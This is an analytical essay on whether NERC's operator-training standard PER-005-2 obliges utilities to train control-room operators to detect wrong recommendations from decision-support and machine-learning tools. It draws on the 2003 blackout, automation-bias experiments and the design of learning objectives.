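NERC published a generic task list with the first draft of PER-005-1 in September 2006. The version in the August 2007 draft, which NERC later dropped, has 374 entries, some of them duplicates.

All three ways of listing the overloaded line have counterparts there. One entry is to manage transmission loading by redispatching generators, with no mention of a tool. Another makes using the tool the task: "Utilize the Interchange Distribution Calculator to determine transaction curtailments for transmission load relief". The calculator works out which power sales between regions to cut back when a line is overloaded. In a third, the operator approves or denies transactions based on an analysis from a program that calculates spare transmission capacity.

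Several listed tasks involved checking tools or the data they use. NERC's general control-center tasks included "Evaluate, test, and/or confirm the accuracy of reliability assessment tools." Operators were also to validate field measurements, correct load forecasts against actual load, and check the calculation of area control error, which measures how far a balancing authority's generation and exchanges with neighbours are from target. Other tasks dealt with the loss of tools, including calculating area control error by hand when necessary and taking manual control of generation after part of the automatic system failed. The list does not name the state estimator, the program that turns raw measurements into a consistent picture of the grid, but "reliability assessment tools" is broad enough to include it.

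Even under the draft, a utility could have left out the entry on assessment tools by saying that engineers, not operators, tested them. The list is better evidence for the narrower claim that in 2007 the standard's drafters thought it reasonable to call evaluating a tool an operator's task.

### The objection that tools are only means

A utility might argue that tasks are outcomes and tools are only ways of reaching them. NERC's guidance gives this some support, since it describes a performance standard as the "desired outcome of a task" and its sample tasks name no control-room software. Listing tools could also be impractical, because a control room runs a great many programs and naming each one would obscure the operators' real work. Every software update might then raise the question of whether a task had changed and operators needed re-checking.

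Contrary to the objection, some task lists have included operating a tool as a task. The Department of Energy's sample questionnaire includes "Operate Vibration Detection System", and it lists detecting leaks separately from calibrating an instrument used to detect them. NERC's generic list had entries for operating telecommunications equipment. These examples show that a utility may list its tools, but not that it must.

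A better reply is that even though tasks are outcomes, the skills needed to reach an outcome depend on the means. Two navigators may reach the same harbour, one by satellite and the other by chart, but only the first needs to recognise a false satellite signal. If premise 1 is right and the utility must work out the skills its tasks need, it has to consider how its operators actually perform those tasks.

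The utility can also reasonably argue that an operator who can relieve the line without the advisory doesn't need skill in judging it, because the advisory is only a convenience. That holds where operators calculate the cut themselves and use the advisory as a check, but operators who take the figure from the screen can do the task only if the figure is right or they notice that it is wrong. Premise 2 therefore depends more on how operators do the task than on how the list is worded.

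### What counts as relying on advice

One workable test is whether the operator would have acted differently if the advisory had shown something else. This test is easy to apply to the overloaded line but harder to apply in other cases.

An operator can rely on a tool even when it prompts no action. ERCOT, for example, forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold. An operator who glances at the forecast, sees nothing unusual and carries on has relied on it if a low figure would have prompted a call for more generation, and keeping generation equal to demand is a listed task. New England's tool alerts operators when a line is likely to fail in bad weather, and an operator who changes nothing because no alert has come is relying on the tool without looking at it. Premise 2 holds in these cases, but by the same reasoning it covers almost every display in the control room. That makes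 it a weak basis for a course on any one of them, and the utility can fairly use importance and difficulty ratings to decide which displays need one.

Operators sometimes read an advisory after they have decided what to do. Suppose the operator in the invented example has already worked out that the cut must be 150 MW, then sees that the advisory's figure is 80 MW. If the operator still orders 150 MW, they have not relied on the advisory, and premise 2 fails for that occasion. If they reduce the cut to 80 MW, they have relied on it completely. If the two figures had matched and the operator had therefore skipped a further check, they would have relied on it partly. A utility trains operators for a task rather than a single occasion, so it can't exempt itself by pointing to operators who decide first, unless it requires all of them to do so.

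Following an advisory may also fall outside the listed tasks because of timing. Part 1.1 does not require the utility to list work done outside real time. The California ISO's tool analyses outage requests for the next day, so the people who review its results overnight may not be performing a real-time task.

Premise 2 is strongest when the advice replaces a study that the operator used to run. The 2007 list included using load-flow models, which calculate how power will divide among the lines, to find the best arrangement of the system. Someone running such a study by hand must check that the model includes the current outages, so learning to run it includes learning to look for missing outages. Once an advisory supplies the answer, the operator has no independent figure to compare it with. A utility might then delete the study from its task list because software now does the work, and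 the training in checking outages would be dropped too. The operator still gives the order to cut generation, and relieving the line is still on the list, even if the utility says that the checking now belongs to the staff who maintain the software.

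## Whether doing the task well includes catching wrong advice

Premise 3 claims that an operator who cannot catch wrong advice does not perform the task acceptably, and that learning to use a tool does not teach people to notice its mistakes. NERC's guidance largely settles the first claim. The second needs evidence, most of which comes from experiments on older kinds of automation.

### Judging the task by its result

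Reference #1 in PER-005-2's guidelines explains how to write a performance standard for a task. NERC asks for a standard in measurable or observable terms and suggests four things it might cover: how promptly the operator must do the task, how accurately, with what quality, and what response the customer must give. The list does not include how the operator reached the decision. In the sample task on overloads, success means returning the loading to within normal limits, "a number that can be easily verified".

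The operator in the invented example fails by that measure, because the line is still 28 MW over its limit after the recommended cut. It doesn't matter that the utility approved the advisory or that the operator read it correctly. The sample task also calls for "the correct procedure for the circumstances", but the recommended cut suited a network in which the nearby line was still in service.

Because the guidelines aren't binding, a utility could define success as carrying out the advisory's recommendation within five minutes. Operators who followed wrong advice would then pass even if the line stayed overloaded, and capability verification would show only that they could follow instructions on a screen. That seems hard to defend as a standard for relieving an overload.

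A better defence is that operators watch the flow and cut again if the first cut was too small. This works, but it takes time, and promptness is part of the standard. Suppose five minutes pass before the effect of each cut shows up and the advisory issues a new recommendation. If the operator keeps following the advisory, every recommendation uses the same wrong estimate, so each cut removes only 53% of the remaining overload (0.40 ÷ 0.75). The excess falls from 60 MW to 28, then 13, then 6, and after 15 minutes the line is still over its limit. An operator who catches the error, by seeing that the first cut did only about half of what it should have done, can order the missing 70 MW straight away and finish within ten minutes.

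Whether watching the flow is enough therefore depends on how long the utility allows. An excess of 28 MW on a 1,000 MW line is under 3%, and many lines could carry that for a few more minutes without harm. But in some tasks the operator has nothing to watch. Operators often cut generation because of a flow that would appear only if another line failed, which no meter can show. They may not discover a wrong forecast of battery charge until the batteries run out hours later. To catch errors like these, the operator has to doubt the advice before acting on it.

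A performance standard can reasonably require operators to catch only those errors that the information in front of them would expose. They can't know about an outage if it is missing from the advisory and every other display and nobody has phoned about it. The invented example falls within this limit as long as the outage appears somewhere in the control room.

### Failures that look like normal service

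Unlike tool losses, tool errors give no obvious sign of trouble. They come in several kinds, which differ in what might expose them.

| Kind of tool error | What the operator sees | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing input | A normal recommendation, calculated for a different network | Comparing the inputs with the current outages |
| Outdated output | The last good result, still on display | A time stamp, or a figure that has stopped changing |
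| Missed event | Nothing | The operator's own look at the grid |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A precise figure for a situation the model has rarely met | Knowing where the model's past data are thin |
| Wrong explanation | A fluent reason that doesn't fit the facts | Checking the stated reason against the data |

A tool loss can become a tool error if a program stops but its last results stay on the screen, because the tool still appears to be working. Unfamiliar conditions are a bigger problem for machine learning than for conventional network calculations, whose equations hold in any weather. A model trained on ten mild winters may produce a precise-looking but unreliable number in an ice storm.

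Wrong explanations are the newest kind of wrong advice. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) compares the facts with explanations that a language model wrote in an energy-grid setting. Its central assumption is that a well-formed but wrong explanation will mislead the operator who reads it. The researchers call this plausible but did not test it on operators, who might have noticed the mismatches as the researchers did.

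### The blackout of August 2003

Control-room tools were failing silently long before machine learning was introduced. On August 14, 2003, soon after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The operators' screens stayed on but showed no new alarms. The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated that day's blackout found that for more than an hour nobody in the control room realized the software had failed. At 2:32, the neighbouring company American Electric Power called about a major line that had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the call without checking why the caller's information differed from his own. Three of the area's 345-kilovolt lines failed between 3:05 and 3:41, and the cascade that followed cut off power to some 50 million people.

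Shortly after noon, MISO, the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy's area, could not get a good solution from its state estimator because the program's model did not include a line outage. An analyst switched off the automatic runs, fixed the problem, and forgot to switch them back on. When staff discovered this, a second outage missing from the model kept the program from solving. It was fully back in service at 4:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

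FirstEnergy's dead alarms were a tool error. MISO's trouble was partly a tool loss, because its staff could see that the state estimator was not solving. For a while, though, they did not know it had stopped running. The missing outages were the same kind of fault as in the invented example.

The blackout is good evidence that doing the task well includes catching wrong advice. FirstEnergy's operators were using their tools as they normally did during that hour, but they were clearly not doing their job acceptably. The blackout is weaker evidence that training is the cure. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that parts of the system had failed and did not tell the operators, and telephoning them would have been a quicker remedy than training. Still, the task force thought training was part of the answer, as its recommendation on "abnormal automation system activity" shows.

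### What operators told NERC

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning in real-time operations. It included a survey with 47 respondents, of whom 47% (about 22 people) disagreed or strongly disagreed that they would know when a tool was giving a bad answer. The sample is too small to represent the continent's operators, and the question measures confidence, not skill at spotting bad answers. But the result casts some doubt on the argument that any competent operator can already spot them.

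The white paper also calls for utilities to have operators practise coping with failures of machine-learning tools, a modest extension of the state-estimator exercises that control rooms already run. The new exercises would have to cover wrong results as well as lost tools, though, because an operator who has practised working without the state estimator may never have had to decide whether a live result is wrong.

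White papers aren't binding, so a utility would not violate PER-005-2 by ignoring this one. It matters to premise 3 as evidence that NERC regards the problem as one for operators and their trainers as well as the engineers who build the tools.

### Warning people and showing them a failure

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), a Berlin study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, is the closest test of whether training people to operate a tool is enough. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft cabin, and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. A decision aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. The students could also call up tank levels, gas flows and a four-minute history of the readings, so they could find faults themselves and check the aid's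 diagnoses.

The students spent the first four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. In the second session they learned to use the aid, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout the training. For the rest, it failed to report two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter's feedback made them aware of both. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and met 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

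| Mistake in the test | Students who had only the warning | Students who had met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Besides training in how to operate the aid, the students in the middle column had a warning, an instruction to cross-check and half a day of practice without the aid. Four in five still overlooked the first fault that the aid failed to report. This result strongly supports premise 3, within the limits of a sample of 23 students.

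By the second missed fault, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from being told about it. A utility's operators would also learn this on the job, but only after missing something on the real grid. A simulator is meant to let them make that mistake in training instead.

The false diagnosis is harder for either side to use as evidence. Seventeen of the 23 students followed it, and training that included missed faults made no difference. The few who caught it had been more careful on the earlier faults, looking at 89% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 49% among those who were later fooled. But a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading that could have proved it wrong, so a course that only tells operators to check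 will not help everyone.

The students had practised with missed faults, not false diagnoses, and that probably matters. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, which Manzey, Bahner and Hueper reported in 2006, where participants practised with false diagnoses instead. They later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received the warning, but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail.

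Another experiment on a simulated process plant supports the same conclusion. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an automatic repair system that was fully reliable, prone to wrong diagnoses, or prone to missing faults. A week later they worked for three hours with a system that failed in both ways. Over-reliance was very high among people who had trained on missed faults when the system gave a wrong diagnosis, and wrong diagnoses led to many more operator errors than missed faults did. Any differences in trust from the training disappeared during the test.

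These results suggest that drilling operators on missing alarms would do little to prepare them for the overloaded line, where the danger is a wrong recommendation. The utility would have to show them wrong recommendations in training. For a tool like New England's line-failure alert, it would have to run an exercise in which a line fails but the alert never comes.

A tool's failure to warn may be particularly hard to notice when people have several displays to watch. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. The participants overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures of any kind when they were busy. Storms are among the busiest times in a control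 room, and they are also when a missed warning would do the most damage.

None of these participants was running a power grid. Students with a day's training lack an operator's habits and fear of a blackout, and the aids in the Berlin laboratory were conventional automation. Romeo and Conti (2025) note in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that research on over-reliance in workplaces with modern AI remains limited. The experiments make it unlikely that people learn to detect a tool's failures just by learning to use it, but they can't be used to estimate how often control-room operators would miss those failures.

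### Grid operators with a real tool

TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, has put an AI-based tool called GridOptions into one of its control rooms. The tool proposes ways to prevent congestion up to 24 hours ahead, mostly by switching equipment in substations. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested it with all eight senior operators who use it (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, 2025).

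Each operator worked through 11 sub-tasks in the control room. None failed a sub-task, four needed no help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. The researchers then watched three of the operators use the tool freely and found that they worked almost exactly as the designers had intended, with very little effort. The operators' trust in the tool was moderate, at 69 out of 100.

This is close to an ideal result for training in how to operate the tool. The operators could choose the data, find the congested hours, compare strategies and open the drawing that shows which switches to move. But the test did not include a case in which the AI offered a poor solution, and Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing this in further work. An operator could therefore have earned a perfect score without being able to catch wrong advice. A utility that used the same test for its own training would have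 excellent records but would not know whether its operators had this ability, which is what matters for premise 3.

The operators' recorded steps also show where an error could enter. Near the beginning, the operator chooses which day and version of the data to load, the only action in the tool that determines what all the later screens contain. If an operator loaded an old version by mistake, every later step could go smoothly and still produce a switching plan for the wrong network. Training in the tool's menus would teach the operator how to load the data, but not how to recognize an old version three screens later.

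### Leaving it to the contingency analysis

A utility may object that its operators can already check the advice independently. Control rooms run contingency analysis, a program that repeatedly calculates what would happen if a line or generator failed. If an advisory recommends too small a cut, the next run should show that the problem on the line remains, and operators already know how to read those results.

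This objection is strong when the two programs get their information separately. If the contingency analysis includes the outage and the advisory doesn't, their results will disagree, and the operator has good reason to stop. But many tools use the same model of the grid, and an outage missing from the model is missing from every tool that uses it. In 2003, MISO's contingency analysis was no help while the state estimator was down, because the analysis needed the estimator's results.

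The operator also has to use the check. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes how a dispatcher would manage congestion with an AI assistant. The dispatcher receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and a confidence level. They can accept it, ask for more information or an explanation, or look for a different action, perhaps by running their own power-flow calculation. That calculation is optional, and a dispatcher who sees nothing wrong has little reason to run it. The Berlin students could open independent readings with a mouse click, and they looked at about 60% of those they needed.

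A utility can remove the choice by requiring operators to run a separate study before they act on any recommendation. If the study uses its own outage data, premise 3 is much weaker for the errors that the study would catch. Operators would still need to know what to do when the study and the recommendation differ, including which is more likely to be wrong and how to find out. Teaching them this is failure-mode training, although it might take an hour rather than a week. Contingency analysis also does not protect against a bad forecast of battery charge or a wrong explanation of an alarm.

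### Leaving it to experience

An operator who has relieved overloads by hand for 20 years may know roughly how much a given plant affects a given line, and how that changes when a neighbouring line is out. A relief figure of 0.75 might immediately look wrong to that operator. If all of a utility's operators can spot such errors, a systematic approach to training doesn't require the utility to teach them what they already know.

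The nearest evidence from a grid control room is limited. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tested a prototype that used a neural network to recommend actions when contingency analysis found a problem. The test took place at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with a simulated control room. The only participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities, solved a set of scenarios with and without the recommendations.

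In five of the six scenarios, the operator trusted the operating procedures more than the tool on every measure, and he often disregarded its advice. He had sound reasons, since the tool favoured actions that did not match normal procedures and identified equipment by number, although operators know substations by name. His results were about the same with the tool as without it.

But an operator who rejects every recommendation is not catching the tool's errors, and loses the benefit of its correct advice. Wenskovitch and colleagues did not measure whether the participant could tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The participant felt that he had not had enough exposure to the tool to judge its reliability, even after a training session partly meant to provide it. So this expert, at least, did not think he could judge from general experience when to believe the tool.

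The broader research gives less reason to rely on experience as a safeguard. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports over-reliance in experienced people as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Experience may also become less protective over time, because veterans developed their feel for an overloaded line by doing the calculation, and a recruit who has always had the advisory may never acquire it.

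A utility can still rely on experience if it checks whether its operators can catch wrong advice, for example by putting a few wrong recommendations into a simulator exercise and seeing who notices. It can't infer that skill from years of service with different tools.

### Fixing the tool instead

The most serious objection is that training is the wrong remedy, and under the Department of Energy's method that question must be settled first. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes over-reliance to a combination of users, technical design and organisations, but training addresses only the users.

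Some designs look promising. GridOptions presents evidence for and against several options, which its developers expect to reduce both blind acceptance and blind rejection. But showing more than one answer may not be enough. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI model's two leading answers to general questions. On 122 low-confidence items, this made people much more accurate where the model was right, but not noticeably more accurate on the 76 items where it was wrong. The imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. A control-room version of that design might ask the operator to confirm the current outages before the advisory displays a recommended cut.

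Explanations are a less reliable fix. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people switched to the AI's suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, so they were exercising some judgement, but not much. Written explanations were the most convincing kind for people without AI experience, whether or not the suggestion was correct. An advisory that gives reasons for a bad recommendation could therefore do more harm than one that shows only a number.

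Giving the tool a smaller role may not solve the problem either. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared aids that took over different amounts of the work and found complacency with all of them. Design can make errors rarer and easier to see, but the utility still needs operators who check for them.

The review of complacency and bias offers the utility a stronger point. It concludes that over-reliance on decision aids "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. If that means training is useless, the argument for a duty may fail, because a method that matches remedies to problems can hardly oblige a utility to provide training that doesn't work.

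The Berlin results suggest a narrower reading, that training reduces some errors but eliminates none. Far fewer students overlooked a missed fault after meeting others in training, though some still did. Meeting false diagnoses made participants check more, but that does not necessarily mean they were fooled less often. Utilities already train operators to restore the grid after a blackout without expecting the training to guarantee a smooth restoration.

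So teaching people to operate a tool, even with a warning added, does not reliably enable them to catch wrong advice, and premise 3 holds for any task in which operators depend on the advisory and have no required separate check. How much failure-mode training would help is less certain, particularly for wrong recommendations. A utility could reasonably put most of its effort into the tool and the procedure, and use training for the errors that remain.

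Training of this kind is starting to appear. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, outlines an AI literacy course from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, with modules on judging a model's performance, data quality and robustness. In an exercise for one tool, trainees study examples the model classified correctly and incorrectly, then sort them and note what distinguishes them. This is more specific than a general warning and closer to what worked in Berlin, because trainees see the tool's own mistakes. However, the mistakes are labelled, and trainees have time to think. Fallon gives no results for the course.

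## What the learning objectives would have to say

Premise 4 is that the training must include whatever the analysis finds necessary. A utility might analyse the task of relieving an overloaded line and conclude that its operators need to catch wrong recommendations. That conclusion doesn't change the training until someone turns it into something to teach and test. Part 1.2 of R1, which covers this step, requires the utility to design and develop training materials "according to its training program", based on the task list.

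Part 1.2 ties the training materials to the tasks and doesn't mention the skills behind them. The matching severity level doesn't mention those skills either, and defines a High violation as a failure to base the materials on the task list. A utility could therefore argue that a course on relieving overloads satisfies part 1.2, whatever its analysis found about bad advice from decision-support tools.

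NERC evidently expected utilities to use the findings in their training. When it dropped the 32-hour minimum, it reasoned that each utility would write the hours its analysis called for into its training program. If a utility could find that its operators needed 40 hours and schedule none, the analysis would be a poor substitute for the minimum. The guidelines likewise start with skills and then turn to the training needed to achieve them. Neither the rationale nor the guidelines are binding, but together they make it hard to defend an analysis that has no effect on the training.

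In the handbook that FERC declined to make mandatory, the U.S. Department of Energy advises including any knowledge, skill or ability the analysis identifies in a learning objective, unless trainees are supposed to have it when they arrive. This advice is very close to premise 4, and its exception is sensible and fits FERC's remarks on skill gaps. Premise 4 needs the same limit, so that the training must cover what the analysis finds necessary and the operators can't already do.

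### From a skill to an objective

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Developing Learning Objectives* divides a learning objective into three parts: the action the trainee must exhibit, the conditions under which it takes place, and the standard of satisfactory performance. NERC's sample task on overloads already has this form. The action is to implement the correct procedure, the condition is a breach of an operating limit, and the standard is that loading is within normal limits.

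The main handbook uses two levels of objective. A terminal objective comes from the task statement and describes what the trainee can do when the training ends, so NERC's sample task could serve as one almost unchanged. Enabling objectives fall under the terminal objective and come from the skills and knowledge the task requires. Catching a wrong recommendation would normally be an enabling objective, so a utility can have a good terminal objective for overloads and still leave out tool errors.

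Suppose the analysis has produced the skill "decide whether to accept the recommendation". The designer begins with a verb for something an instructor can observe. "Understand the advisory's limits" is unsuitable because an instructor can't observe understanding. The handbook defines many verbs, including "detect" (to discover that something is present) and "compare" (to look for resemblances or differences).

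The designer next has to decide, in the conditions, whether the recommendation in the exercise will be right or wrong. If the conditions say only "Given a recommendation from the advisory", the instructor chooses and may never pick a wrong one.

A learning objective's standard may specify completeness, accuracy or speed. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that without a standard, people can inflate or lower their expectations, which makes evaluations less reliable. One instructor might pass an operator who frowned at the 80 MW figure but ordered the cut anyway, while another would require the operator to reject the figure. NERC's guidance helps somewhat with what to measure. The 2007 version included a question about what "response or outcome" the operator must achieve, but the current text includes only a question about the customer's response.

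The designer can then check the objective against the job. *Design And Development Of Training Programs*, a set of evaluation criteria not on PER-005-2's reference list, calls for objectives that describe the knowledge and skills required for successful job performance. An objective that covers only menus does not meet this criterion if doing the job well also requires judging what the menus display.

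### Three objectives for the overloaded line

These invented objectives use the line from the earlier example, in rising order of demand:

- **Operate the advisory.** Given an overloaded line and the congestion advisory in normal service, open the recommendation and order the proposed change in generation within three minutes, without error.
- **State when the advisory is unreliable.** Without notes, list four conditions under which its recommendation may be wrong, and name the display that would expose each one.
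- **Detect a wrong recommendation.** Given a simulated overload, the usual displays and a recommendation that ignores a current outage, reject the recommendation and bring the line within its limit in eight minutes.

| Objective | Test | Reading of R1 that it would satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | An instructor watches the trainee and marks each step on a checklist | R1 requires only its four listed parts, so materials based on the task are enough |
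| State | A short-answer quiz | The utility must teach the knowledge its analysis identifies, but decides how far to take it |
| Detect | Several simulator runs, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice | The training must leave operators able to perform the task acceptably |

If the advisory is mistaken, the operating objective rewards the wrong behaviour. An operator who orders the 80 MW cut in two minutes passes, while one who takes four because they stopped to compare outage lists fails. A designer could fix this by following the handbook's sample performance test, which marks certain steps as critical, so that missing one fails the whole test. The handbook also recommends building tests around important decision points. "Confirm that the recommendation includes the current outages" could be a critical step, but the utility would then have added a skill beyond operating the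 tool.

A quiz on the advisory's weaknesses takes little effort and has some value, since operators who know that it can miss an outage know where to look. But a warning alone did not keep most of the Berlin students from overlooking the first missed fault. The quiz answers would also count as knowledge of facts, the lowest of the handbook's three levels, below comprehension and application. According to the handbook, a test made up mostly of facts doesn't represent objectives set at a higher level.

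Multiple-choice questions, which the handbook suggests for verbs such as "discriminate", are a useful middle option between the quiz and the simulator. A trainer could print six recommendations, each with the outages and line flows at the time, and ask which ones the operator should reject. This tests judgement on real material without special equipment, but operators have more time than they would in a control room, and they can infer from the question that something is probably wrong.

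The time limit in the detection objective determines whether the operator has to question the tool's advice before acting on it. With the same five-minute delay as before, an operator who follows the advice and then corrects the shortfall finishes at minute ten. An operator who first spends three minutes comparing the outages and running a separate study, then orders the full 150 MW, finishes at minute eight. Both meet a ten-minute limit, but only the second meets an eight-minute limit. A utility should choose the eight-minute limit only if the equipment or the procedure requires that speed.

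Runs with correct advice matter as much as runs with wrong advice. If every recommendation in the exercise is wrong, an operator can pass by rejecting everything, a habit that would make the advisory useless in service. A single run is also inadequate, because an operator who guesses at random has a 50% chance of passing. With six runs, the chance of guessing all of them correctly falls to 1 in 64.

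The runs could also serve as an entry-level test, which the handbook allows before training so that people don't waste time on objectives they have mastered. Premise 4 doesn't require the utility to teach the skill to operators who pass this test.

### What the simulator rule requires

Requirement R4 doesn't require a detection exercise, though it seems the natural place for one. It applies only to organisations that control facilities with critical limits (Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits) or have measures for dealing with a breach of those limits. An organisation that comes under the rule has 12 months to comply. Others may train their operators without simulation.

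Where R4 applies, the utility must provide emergency training using a simulator, virtual technology or something else that "replicates the operational behavior of the BES" (the Bulk Electric System, NERC's term for the high-voltage grid). A decision-support tool's recommendation is not part of the grid's behaviour, except in the loose sense that operators act on it. A simulator that reproduces flows, voltages and line failures therefore meets the rule even if it includes no decision-support tool, or includes one that is always right.

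Bose, Podmore and Spanel describe R4 as an example of the need for simulation in training on certain topics, but emergency operations is the only topic it specifies. According to NERC's rationale, R4 mandates particular training technologies and doesn't even require training on the critical limits that make a utility subject to the rule. It would be odd for R4 to require utilities to simulate a faulty advisory when it leaves out those limits, its most obvious subject.

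The supporting material is no more specific. NERC's *PER-005-1 Reference Document* (2008) includes a Georgia Institute of Technology definition of simulation as designing a model of a system and experimenting with it to understand its behaviour or evaluate strategies. Under that definition, a trainer could model the advisory as well as the grid, but doesn't have to. As evidence for R4, NERC asks for training records showing that people completed training that included simulation, and the only severity level covers a utility that didn't provide such training on time or at all.

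The handbook describes a simulator more broadly, as a device that duplicates the appearance of the workplace, its normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and "indications associated with the actual work environment". The advisory's output is one of those indications. The handbook also suggests a simulator for tasks that involve diagnosis under stress, or that trainees would rarely meet during ordinary on-the-job training. Responding to a wrong recommendation during a storm fits both descriptions. But the handbook also notes that simulators are expensive and instructs designers to weigh the setting against their resources. Any obligation to simulate a failing advisory would come from R1 and the utility's own analysis.

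The exercise can be simple. A training team with a copy of the advisory could connect it to the simulated grid, take a second line out of service, and leave that outage out of the advisory's data. The advisory would then produce the bad recommendation by itself. A team without a copy could show the 80 MW figure on a screen and use the simulator to calculate how the cut affects the flow.

### Objectives in the continuing-education program

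NERC does require learning objectives in its continuing-education program. System operators maintain their NERC certificates by completing hours of approved training. For a course to count toward those hours, its provider must state the learning objectives and assess whether participants have met them.

These rules cover operators' certificates and course approval, and are separate from PER-005-2, which covers a utility's training program for its own tasks. Training can satisfy part 1.2 without earning any hours, and an approved course can earn hours even if it covers nothing on the utility's list. So a utility that writes no objectives for an in-house lesson may be unable to offer it for credit, but that omission alone doesn't violate PER-005-2.

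The rules also don't specify what the objectives should be about. "Open the recommendation and order the proposed change" is a clear objective that an instructor can assess, but a course built on it could teach nothing about errors. The standard's guidelines refer utilities to a list of recognised topics in the certification program's manual. The topics in the 2008 NERC document include forecasting tools, power system study tools and the Interchange Distribution Calculator, under the heading "Technologies and Tools". NERC evidently considered tools a proper subject for operator training well before machine-learning advisories arrived, but a topic heading doesn't specify whether trainers should teach how to use a tool or how it fails.

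### Failures that nobody can list

The main handbook comes closest to failure-mode training in an optional template for writing learning objectives about plant systems. One objective in the template is to recognise the failure modes of each chemistry monitor in the system. Others are to identify the conditions that verify an alarm and to describe how the design of the controls might contribute to mistakes. The U.S. Department of Energy says objectives should cover the knowledge needed under both routine and abnormal conditions.

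A utility can object that a chemistry monitor is a poor model for a machine-learning advisory. Engineers can take a monitor apart and list most of the ways it fails. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a learned model will fail, because its behaviour depends on its past data and on the combination of conditions it meets next. Even the developer may not know why a particular recommendation was wrong. An objective to recognise all the advisory's failure modes would therefore be impossible to teach or test. Worse, operators who had memorised a list of six might trust the tool too much when none of the six applied.

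This is a good argument against a catalogue but a weaker one against failure-mode training, because an operator can check a recommendation without knowing what has gone wrong inside the model. An objective could read: "Given any recommendation from the advisory, compare its outages with the current ones before acting, compare the predicted change in flow with the actual change afterwards, and stop following the advisory if either comparison fails."

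For the second comparison, suppose the utility accepts a result within 20% of the prediction. The advisory predicts that the flow will fall by 60 MW, so any fall between 48 and 72 MW passes. The actual fall is 32 MW, and the operator stops relying on the tool. The check works the same way whether the cause was a missing outage, old data or a storm unlike any in the model's records. The utility would have to set the margin from experience, since with a margin of 2% operators would reject plenty of sound advice.

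Other advisories need different checks. An operator can compare an earlier forecast of battery charge with the actual charge. A tool that warns of line failures is harder to check, because when it misses an event, the operator has no recommendation to compare. The objective would have to require operators to check the weather and line conditions at set times, whether or not an alert had appeared. Cross-checks also fail if both figures come from the same faulty data.

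People can also run checks without thinking about the results, and some of the Berlin students followed the false diagnosis even after checking everything. The standard in the objective should therefore apply to the operator's decision to accept or reject the tool's output, and ticking "outages compared" shouldn't be enough to pass.

### The least that premise 4 would demand

If operators depend on the advisory for a task, premise 4 requires at least one enabling objective, which is that they can carry out a suitable cross-check and, if it fails, complete the task by another method. A utility could add this to its existing lesson on overloads without cataloguing the model's faults or buying a simulator. It could also write the objective into the exercise, since part 1.2 no longer explicitly requires learning objectives. If the utility has several advisories, one lesson might cover the common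 method, but each tool would need its own cross-check.

It is less certain that operators must also practise on a wrong recommendation, because no part of R1 prescribes a form of exercise. The best argument that they must is that, under the guidelines, a systematic approach determines whether the learner can perform the task acceptably. A utility can't determine that from a test in which the advisory is always right. It could find out with a single printed case that has an outage missing, which would be more useful than a warning on a slide.

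Premise 4 applies only to what a utility's analysis has found, so, awkwardly, it constrains careful utilities more than careless ones. A utility that records "decide whether to accept the recommendation" as a necessary skill, and then teaches operators only how to use the screens, has contradicted its own analysis. The premise applies to a utility that never looked beyond the operating procedure only if "a systematic approach" required a deeper analysis to begin with.

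## New tools, re-checking operators and the yearly evaluation

A utility may have written its task list and verified its operators' capabilities years before a decision-support tool is introduced in the control room. PER-005-2 requires it to revisit both. Under Requirement R3, the utility must verify capabilities again when tasks are added or modified, and under part 1.4 of R1 it must evaluate its training program every calendar year. Either duty could lead the utility to cover tool errors in its training, even if its original analysis never mentioned them.

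Under R3, one check per task can last an operator's whole career unless the task is modified. Suppose an operator passed in 2019 by running a study and working out by hand how much generation to cut, but now takes the figure from an advisory. Unless that change counts as modifying the task, the 2019 check still satisfies R3, although nobody has verified that the operator can do the job as it is now done. According to the rationale in NERC's *Reliability Standard PER-005-2*, R3 lets a utility create a baseline for assessing training needs, but in this case the baseline would describe a skill the operator may no longer use.

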